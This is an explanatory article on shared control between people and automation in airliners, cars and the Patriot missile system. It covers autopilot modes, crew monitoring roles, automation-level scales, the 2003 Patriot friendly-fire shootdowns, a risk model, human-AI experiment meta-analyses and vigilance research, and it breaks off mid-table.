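# Joint control by people and machines in aircraft and other vehicles, and the risks when each monitors the other

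## How a person and a machine share control of an aircraft

Joint control is any arrangement in which a person and a machine can both affect the motion of the same vehicle or system. Nearly every airline flight works this way, as do many weapon systems and many cars, which can steer within a lane while the driver watches the road.

Before departure the pilots type the route, the aircraft's weight and other data into the flight management system, a computer that works out the path and speeds for the whole trip. On the runway one pilot steers by hand while, on many types, the autothrottle sets the engine power. During the climb that pilot switches on the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a heading, a height or a path. From then until shortly before landing, the pilots mostly choose targets and the automation flies the aircraft to them. Some targets come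 from the flight management system, and the pilots dial in others on a panel under the windscreen, for example when a controller orders a descent. Near the runway the pilot usually switches the autopilot off and lands by hand, though in thick fog a suitably equipped aircraft can land itself.

Even when pilots fly by hand, their inputs often go through a computer. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. On a modern Airbus in normal operation, moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, and the computers work out which surfaces to deflect and how far. The pilot and the computers therefore both play a part in moving the controls, even when the autopilot is off.

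The autopilot and autothrottle work in modes, which are settings that determine the automation's objective and how it responds to the pilot. Some modes hold the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose, and others by adding or reducing engine thrust. If the aircraft gets too slow, the nose may drop or the thrust may increase, depending on the mode, even when the panel shows the same chosen speed. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will therefore expect the wrong response. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines, recommends that pilots read those labels after every change they select and again after any distraction.

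### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot monitoring's job as watching the state of the aircraft and its systems, calling out deviations from the intended path and intervening if necessary. The roles do not depend on rank, and captains and first officers commonly swap them between flights. According to the ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, the industry used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying".

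The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. The FAA considers that pilot to be always controlling the airplane, whether the automatic systems are on or off, and says the pilot must hand over the role before doing anything that would distract from it. This is a rule about responsibility and is not literally true in cruise, when the autopilot moves the control surfaces. The FAA's reason for the rule is that airline policies that deal only with the use of automation can end up placing responsibility for the flightpath on the automation.

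In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace the habit of cross-checking to crashes such as that of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, where a faulty landing-gear indicator had drawn the crew's attention away from flying. Since then, crews have trained on the assumption that individual pilots will make errors and that the crew as a whole has to catch them. Before changing an autopilot mode, a pilot announces the change and makes sure the other pilot is paying attention. Both then watch what the aircraft does.

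Crews also have a procedure for disagreement, which everyone on the flight deck knows in advance. If the aircraft drifts above its approach path, the pilot monitoring tells the pilot flying. In the FAA's example, if the pilot flying doesn't respond to two successive challenges, the pilot monitoring takes over, announces "I have control, going around" and breaks off the landing.

There is usually no such conversation between a pilot and an autopilot. Which of them gives way depends on how the system was designed, and designers have taken several approaches.

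### Four forms of joint control

In supervised automation, the machine acts and a person watches, ready to take over. The standard example is an airliner in cruise, where the autopilot holds the flight path for hours while the pilots compare what the aircraft is doing with what they expect.

Control can also pass back and forth, with one party at a time having all of it, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot on final approach. Researchers call this traded control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a version of it for a driving simulator. When the driver turned the wheel with a torque above 0.2 newton-metres, which is a very light pull, the automation's steering authority fell to zero. It returned gradually once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Supervised automation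 often ends in a trade, so both forms can occur on one flight, but they fail differently. A supervisor may not notice a problem, while a trade can go wrong even when both parties have the right information about the flight, for instance if the pilot believes the autopilot is still on after it has disconnected.

Blended control, which the technical literature often calls shared control, combines the commands of a person and a machine at the same moment. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) defines shared control as a person and an automated system doing a single task through a single input, such as a steering wheel. George and colleagues also tested this form. The driver and the automation both applied torque to the same wheel, and the combined torque steered the car. A driver who disagreed with the automation had to keep pushing against it.

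Automation can also limit or overrule the person. Envelope protection is flight software that prevents or resists commands beyond set limits of speed, angle or load. If the pilot of a modern Airbus pulls the stick fully back in normal operation, the computers raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the wing. The pilot otherwise keeps control. Other systems can take full control of the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft at an airport if its pilot becomes unable to fly. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* that the FAA approved the system for the E1000 AX on 30 September 2026.

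### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried for almost fifty years to rank such arrangements on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does the thinking. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, it acts without asking and need not report what it did. The scale measures how much say the person has in a single decision.

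For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from 0, where the person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. At Level 1 the car gives sustained help with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible. Most driving automation on sale works at this level, according to George and colleagues. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task under defined conditions, and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system no longer needs the person as a fallback within its defined conditions. The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls systems up to Level 2 "driver support systems" and those from Level 3 up "automated driving systems".

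The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a third scale, for systems that contain machine learning. The levels help determine what evidence a manufacturer has to supply. The table below combines the classification in EASA's March 2024 concept paper with Level 0 from EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| EASA level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
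|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not stated |
| 1A | Helps the user to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, with the user directing its decisions | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety, after an alert | Limited |
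| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

All three scales are useful for rough communication. None of them identifies, from its number alone, who prevails in a disagreement or who is checking whom. The two simulator set-ups of George and colleagues are a good illustration, because both imitated Level 2 driving. In every automated trial the system steered towards a collision with a motorcyclist and gave no warning, and the driver had to prevent it. Under traded control a light pull on the wheel removed the automation from the steering altogether. Under blended control the automation went on steering towards the motorcycle while the driver fought it. The SAE number was the same and the distribution of authority was not. (The 24 participants came from one university community, so the study is thin evidence about drivers in general, but this point does not depend on them.)

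Even at a low level of driving automation, the person does not always have final control. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that vehicles at any level may have crash-avoidance systems that intervene. A car whose driver does nearly all the driving may still brake without the driver's command.

A single scale of automation levels suits aircraft even less well, because pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system independently and in many combinations. The FAA therefore advises airlines not to define their procedures by rigid levels, except for everything on and everything off. EASA's number has a different limitation, because it records the system's highest capability and stays the same throughout a flight, even when the pilot is using much less of that capability.

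Unlike the other two scales, EASA's has a column for authority, by which EASA means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. In what follows, authority means the power to have one's command carried out when person and machine disagree. The two definitions can give different results. At Level 2B, the user has only partial authority in EASA's sense because the system takes some decisions alone, but the user can intervene in every action and so can prevail in any disagreement they notice in time. The column also covers only how far the person can oversee the machine, and has no entry for a machine that oversees the person.

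### Written rules and learned behaviour

The automation on the flight described above is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules, such as adding thrust when the speed falls below the target. Engineers can trace such behaviour to a written requirement, and pilots can learn the main rules from a manual. A machine-learned system gets its behaviour from examples instead, and nobody writes the rules it applies. To build one that recognises runways, developers might show a model many labelled images and adjust its parameters until its answers match the labels.

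Using a learned system changes what a pilot or an inspector can check. EASA warns that written requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves. Its behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the training process behind it, and it may meet conditions that the data did not cover. A simple monitor can check whether a few sensor readings lie within the expected range, but checking whether a camera image lies within the range of the training images is much more complicated, as EASA acknowledges in its concept paper. Conventional autopilots also surprise pilots, so I would not draw the contrast too sharply.

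 The difference is that an investigator can afterwards find the rule that produced the surprise.

In the autumn of 2026, most machine-learning systems for the cockpit were advisory or still under test. EASA expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Its 2024 concept paper had ruled out machine learning, for the time being, in components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover the functions whose failure would endanger an aircraft most. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that Airbus expected the first uses of its agreement with the French AI company Mistral to be in documentation and pilot assistance. In military aviation, AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports flight tests of two cockpit algorithms meant for a version of the fighter due in the 2030s.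 Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counts more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits.

No learned system in these examples has sole control of an airliner, but regulators are preparing for systems with more authority. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

### Mutual monitoring

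Some newer systems monitor the pilot. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* describes Air-Guardian, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracks a pilot's eyes and assists when attention wavers. Shively and colleagues at NASA and San Jose State University argue that the pilot and the automation must monitor each other. In their proposal, the automation would check whether the pilot is doing tasks on time, and might track heart rate and gaze for signs of incapacitation, a partial or complete loss of the ability to do the job. If the pilot left the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation might alert air traffic control or, in an extreme case, take control. The pilot would need to see the reasoning behind the automation's advice and whether its monitoring was working.

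In mutual monitoring, the person checks the machine for errors while the machine checks the person. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some that the other would miss. But a monitor needs some control over the aircraft to correct an error, and that control also lets it introduce errors of its own.

Automation may push an aircraft's nose down while the pilot is pulling up. This corrects the pilot's mistake if the wing is about to stall, but if a faulty sensor is falsely indicating a stall, the pilot has to correct the automation. The two cases may feel the same to the pilot for the first few seconds, and software that relies on that one sensor cannot distinguish them either. A design that always lets the pilot override the automation fails in the first case, and the reverse design fails in the second.

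## Whether joint control is worse than a person or a machine alone

If a second controller adds more risk than it removes, a vehicle would be safer with only one. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, came close to this view after more than 35 years of involvement with the Patriot missile system. The Patriot, which is ground-based, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) places such systems on a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman. The machine is not reliable enough to work without people, and the people watching it cannot be counted on to step in when it fails.

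### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the interception. Hawley objects that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence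 the computer's actions.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both airmen. The British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide and not on the known threat from Iraq.

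The operators had little information they could use to correct the computer. Their screen showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They sent the object an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider picture of the airspace. That left them with the computer's classification and the missing reply. The computer had already used the missing reply to reach its classification, so the two checks could fail together.

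The crew could still have waited, and the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives if the symbol on the screen was correct, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board estimated that they had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, which would leave almost no time for judgement. Accounts also differ on who fired. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the batteries were operating in automatic mode.

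After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, this was a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

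US Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different account. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the command centre then ordered the launch. The two accounts conflict on that order. If Hawley's is correct, the F/A-18 is the clearer example of a fault in joint control, because a safeguard meant to give people the final decision worked only if they remembered which mode the computers were in.

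Even so, neither case shows a crew doing worse than the computer would have done alone. The computer had misclassified the Tornado, and by Hawley's account it had produced the false track that led to the second launch. The human check failed both times, but in automatic mode with its launchers ready, the computer would presumably have fired both times with nobody present.

The better argument for Hawley's claim concerns the decision to rely on that check at all. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the experience and training of its crews. It is hard to imagine commanders leaving an unattended Patriot switched on beneath thousands of friendly flights. Having a crew made the system acceptable to use despite its errors, although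 the crew could do little to correct them.

The friendly-fire record of US Patriot units looks much worse when measured against engagements than against coalition sorties. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the same two losses with some 41,000 coalition sorties, a rate of about one per 20,000. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. People working without the automatic mode might have spared the two aircraft, but they would have struggled to stop the missiles.

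The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, immediately withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority in 2017. The Army added oversight to the chain of command, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. In 2006 it also tested a larger control centre at battalion level, on the view that two people in a van could no longer do the job. Friendly-fire errors were still frequent in that test. A decade later, Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that crews still moved on before they became proficient. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control, but Hawley's evidence suggests that control is of limited use to operators who lack the expertise to exercise it.

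### A simple model of the risk

The argument is easier to assess with the risks written out separately. Let p be the chance, on any one trip, that the machine fails in a way that will cause an accident unless someone intervenes. Let c be the chance that the person catches such a failure in time. Failures then get past the person with probability p(1 − c). Let q be the risk that the arrangement itself creates, for instance when a pilot overrides a machine that was right, or gives an order that means something else in the current mode. When these chances are small, the accident risk under joint control is approximately:

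p(1 − c) + q

Suppose that a person alone and the machine alone would each have an accident on 1 trip in 10,000. Suppose also that the person catches 60% of the machine's failures (c = 0.6) and that q is 0.7 in 10,000. The failures that the person misses contribute 0.4 in 10,000. Adding q gives 1.1 in 10,000, which is worse than either alone, even though the person catches most of the machine's failures. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real vehicle.

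Joint control is worse than the machine alone when p(1 − c) + q is greater than p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves the condition:

q > cp

The right-hand side is the risk that the person removes, and q is the risk that the arrangement adds. In the example, the person removes 0.6 in 10,000 and the arrangement adds 0.7 in 10,000, so joint control is worse than the machine alone. Whether it is also worse than the person alone depends on how safe that person would be without the machine.

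Joint control can be safer than a person alone but more dangerous than a machine alone. If engineers make the machine ten times safer and nothing else changes, p falls to 0.1 in 10,000 and the joint risk to 0.74 in 10,000. That is lower than the person's risk alone, 1 in 10,000, but more than seven times the machine's. In practice c would probably fall as well, because people check a reliable machine less closely.

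The model treats p, c and q as separate quantities, but design decisions tend to change them together. A control that lets the pilot disconnect the automation instantly makes it easier to stop both a failing machine and a working one, so it raises both c and q. The presence of a person may also raise p. Igor Cherepinsky, then head of an automated-helicopter programme at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers who don't know how to automate something hand control back to the human, who may have no chance of succeeding. Designers of a machine that works alone could not do that. Comparing joint control with the same machine minus its supervisor therefore leaves out the alternative of a machine designed to work alone.

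Removing the pilots from an airliner would make p enormous, because many autopilots disconnect when they lose the data they need, and with no pilot on board each disconnection could end in a crash. q would have to be very large to outweigh the risk that the pilots remove. The condition q > cp is a more serious worry where the machine can already finish most trips by itself and the person's main job is to watch.

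### Experiments on people working with AI

Experimenters can measure how well the person alone, the machine alone and the two together perform, which accident investigators can almost never do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the tasks were decisions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a hotel review was fake.

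On average, the combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results in different units can be pooled. By convention this is a small effect (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 on the same scale. AI usually helped the people who used it, but on average, leaving each task to whichever did it better alone would have worked better still.

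The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

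Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right. In the model's terms, the weaker reviewers had a large q, because they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. This explanation of the split is a hypothesis, but it fits the Patriot crews, who had to judge a classification with less information and practice than the job required.

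The pattern has held up with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October 2026 the collection held 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The shortfall in 2024 was 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that combinations have got worse. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

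The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Airline crews and automation divide much of their work this way, with the autopilot holding a height while the pilots talk to controllers and plan the approach. The 2024 study included only three experiments with a planned division of labour and could not establish a benefit. The 2026 result is also only a correlation across very different experiments, so it supports the airline arrangement only weakly.

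There are several reasons not to apply these averages to flying. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 study, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Nobody had to fight a machine for a steering wheel or take over a moving vehicle, and no machine could overrule a participant. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, whereas airline pilots train together on known failures and follow agreed procedures. Practice may matter too, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls on researchers in this field to address human learning explicitly.

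Error rates are also much higher in the experiments than in aircraft. A reviewer who is wrong three times in ten gives an experimenter plenty of errors to count. A pilot may supervise an autopilot for years before it fails dangerously, and the outcome then depends on that one intervention, not on average accuracy. Joint control could work better or worse in a cockpit than in the experiments, because pilots have far better training than the participants but far fewer failures to keep them alert. The experiments show that adding a competent person to a competent machine can reduce performance, but not how often that happens in a cockpit.

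### Accident rates of successive airliners

The most automated airliners have the best safety records, which suggests that automation has not made joint control more dangerous overall. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages, and the last column gives the year each average ends.

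| Generation | In service from | Typical cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and autothrottle | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management system, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

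Automation explains only part of the long fall from 2.45 to 0.04. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Engines, air traffic control and weather forecasting improved over the same decades too. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer, because both averages cover the same ten years. Generation 4's rate is still less than a third of generation 3's. But generation 4 aircraft are younger and may fly for different airlines on different routes.

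The types of accident that declined provide a better clue. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% lower in generation 4 aircraft than in generation 3, which the company attributes to envelope protection. The rate of fatal crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between generation 2 and generation 3, which had better navigation displays and a system that warns of terrain ahead. Envelope protection and terrain warnings both let a machine check a pilot, and the accidents that declined are the ones they were designed to prevent. Better training could have contributed, but training alone would not obviously reduce these types of accident more than others. The evidence that machine monitoring helps is fairly strong for these risks.

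Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft flew 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Its figures leave out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate a little without changing the order. The figures also exclude suicide, and with it any crash that a pilot causes deliberately, which is a risk of giving a person authority over the aircraft. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airline association IATA counted eight fatal accidents that year, while Airbus counted three.

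With those reservations, the generation 4 rate sets an upper limit on q. Neither p(1 − c) nor q can be negative, so joint control itself cannot be causing more than the total of about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. Procedures and design keep any dangers it creates on modern airliners very small in absolute terms.

This does not refute Hawley's claim, because every aircraft in the table is under joint control. Even the first jets had autopilots, and no airline flies passengers without pilots. The table compares joint control with less and more automation, and the more automated aircraft have been safer. It does not show whether a purpose-built pilotless airliner would be safer still, and a different division of authority might have prevented some of the few remaining accidents.

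### Partly automated and driverless cars

Some cars now carry passengers without a driver, so road traffic allows a comparison that airlines don't. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

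For cars that a driver must supervise, the evidence is much less favourable. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes. This does not mean that these cars crash more often than ordinary ones.

Comparing the two results does not prove that the supervising driver is the problem. Waymo's taxis worked in mapped areas of a few cities, mostly on ordinary streets, while people use partial automation largely on motorways, where crashes per mile are fewer and of different kinds. Waymo's taxis also carry far more sensors than a typical private car. Insurers usually know whether a car has partial automation but not whether it was on when the car crashed. US regulators collect reports of crashes in which it was on, but not the number of miles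 driven with it on, so the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A fair test would compare the same car on the same roads with and without a supervisor, and no public data set from 2025 comes close to allowing that.

Individual crashes show how supervision can fail. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry's trailer. Neither the car nor Brown braked. A few weeks earlier he had posted a video of the same system apparently saving him from a collision with a lorry. That gave him a reason to trust the system, even though it still depended on him to supervise it.

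Google's car project, which became Waymo in 2016, had already met this problem among its own staff. In the autumn of 2012 it lent automated cars to employees for the motorway part of their commute. The employees promised in writing to pay attention at all times, and they knew that cameras were recording them. Google said in its monthly report from October 2015 that the cameras had recorded one man turning round to search the back seat for his laptop while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. The engineers considered ways of keeping drivers attentive, but they doubted that people who had been encouraged to relax could return to driving quickly enough, so they decided to build a car that would not need its passenger's help.

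That decision concerned ordinary customers. The company kept trained test drivers behind the wheel for years while it developed the system, so it still considered supervision useful when people were paid to watch the car.

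## People as monitors of machines

In the formula p(1 − c) + q, c is the chance that a person catches the machine's failure in time. Catching a failure takes five steps. For example, a pilot supervising the autothrottle on approach has to look at the airspeed, compare it with the correct speed for that point, notice that it is too low, decide that the discrepancy is real, and add thrust.

A pilot who makes an error at any step will miss the failure. If the pilot gets each of the five steps right nine times in ten, c is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so even a supervisor who is fairly good at every step can miss about four failures in ten.

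When people blame inattention, they usually mean that the pilot didn't look. A pilot has dozens of indications to watch, as well as a radio and a checklist, so any one display goes unwatched most of the time. A pilot who does look can still miss a problem if they are mistaken about the automation's mode, because they will compare the reading with the wrong value. A slow drift in speed is also hard to notice, because each glance shows little change from the last.

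Deciding that the discrepancy is real gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose an autopilot is wrong on 1 check in 10,000, and the pilot misreads a display or misremembers a target on 1 check in 100. When the two disagree, the pilot is at fault about 99 times in 100. If the autopilot were also wrong on 1 check in 100, the odds would be about even. Pilots are therefore reasonable to doubt themselves first, but they lose time on the rare occasions when the machine is at fault. If they have a few seconds, checking a separate instrument would settle the matter.

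The last step, acting, needs time too, and sometimes manual skill that has faded through disuse.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of this job is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge begins with designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also check that the automation is working and take over if it is not.

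Engineers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. If the rules for a decision can be written out in full, a computer applies them faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge considers even this impossible when engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

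The operator also lacks the knowledge that comes from doing the work. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching may no longer know the system's condition well enough to take over at once, a problem known as being out of the loop. Good automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so nothing looks unusual until the automation can no longer do so.

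Bainbridge also explains why the obvious remedies work poorly. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. Bainbridge suggests, among other things, automation that fails obviously, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

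Some of this applies less to aircraft than to industrial plants. A pilot cannot recompute the most economical route across an ocean, but does not need to, because the dangerous errors show up in a few quantities such as speed, height and heading. A pilot can check these, but it is harder to keep checking them through thousands of hours in which they are almost always right.

Others object to treating the person as the weak component. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that complex systems work largely because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. They describe operating-theatre teams whose new monitoring equipment made rapid changes in blood pressure hard to follow. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate set-up to get a usable screen, which they came to call the "normal" one. Adaptations like this rarely appear in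 accident reports, so a list of accidents will make people look like worse monitors than they are. This is a reason to prefer experiments that count the problems people catch as well as those they miss.

### Experiments on vigilance

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed faint signals late in their watches. Volunteers sat alone in front of a blank dial for two hours while a pointer moved round it in small jumps, one each second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

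Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody, however motivated, can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening, which would make monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible". Mackworth's figures are less extreme, since the volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end of two hours. However, they knew to expect signals, which came every two and a half minutes on average. Dangerous autopilot failures are far too rare to study in this way.

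Mackworth's volunteers had only one task, whereas most people who supervise machines have other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low through four half-hour sessions, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

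After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability detected only about a third of its misses, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose routine kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which means checking a machine less often or less carefully than its reliability warrants. Changes in a machine's performance repeatedly remind its supervisor to check it. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so the experiment is better evidence about steady automation than about very reliable automation.

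When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. The participants were therefore able to monitor it, but they neglected to because other tasks needed their attention and the automation seemed to be handling this one. This suggests that telling supervisors to try harder will achieve little if their other duties stay the same.

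### Why people watch a reliable machine less closely

Checking a reliable machine takes time and rarely finds a fault. A supervisor who looks at a display 1,000 times and finds nothing wrong has learned, correctly, that the next look will probably find nothing either, but has also had little practice at recognising a failure. Looking less often is sensible, and becomes complacency only if the supervisor checks less than the machine's reliability justifies. It is hard to learn from experience how often to check, because most people will never see the failure that shows they are checking too little.

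A more reliable machine can make the whole arrangement safer even if people monitor it less well. With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 60%, as before, the supervisor misses 0.4 failures in 10,000 trips. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, uncaught failures cannot exceed 0.1 in 10,000, even if the supervisor stops looking altogether. Complacency matters most after a smaller improvement, when the machine is reliable enough to win people's trust but still needs supervision. If the failure rate falls by only a fifth, to 0.8 in 10,000, and the supervisor relaxes and catches 40%, uncaught failures rise to 0.48 in 10,000.

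### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice even though other information shows that it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The experimenters said that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and wrong instructions for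 another six.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
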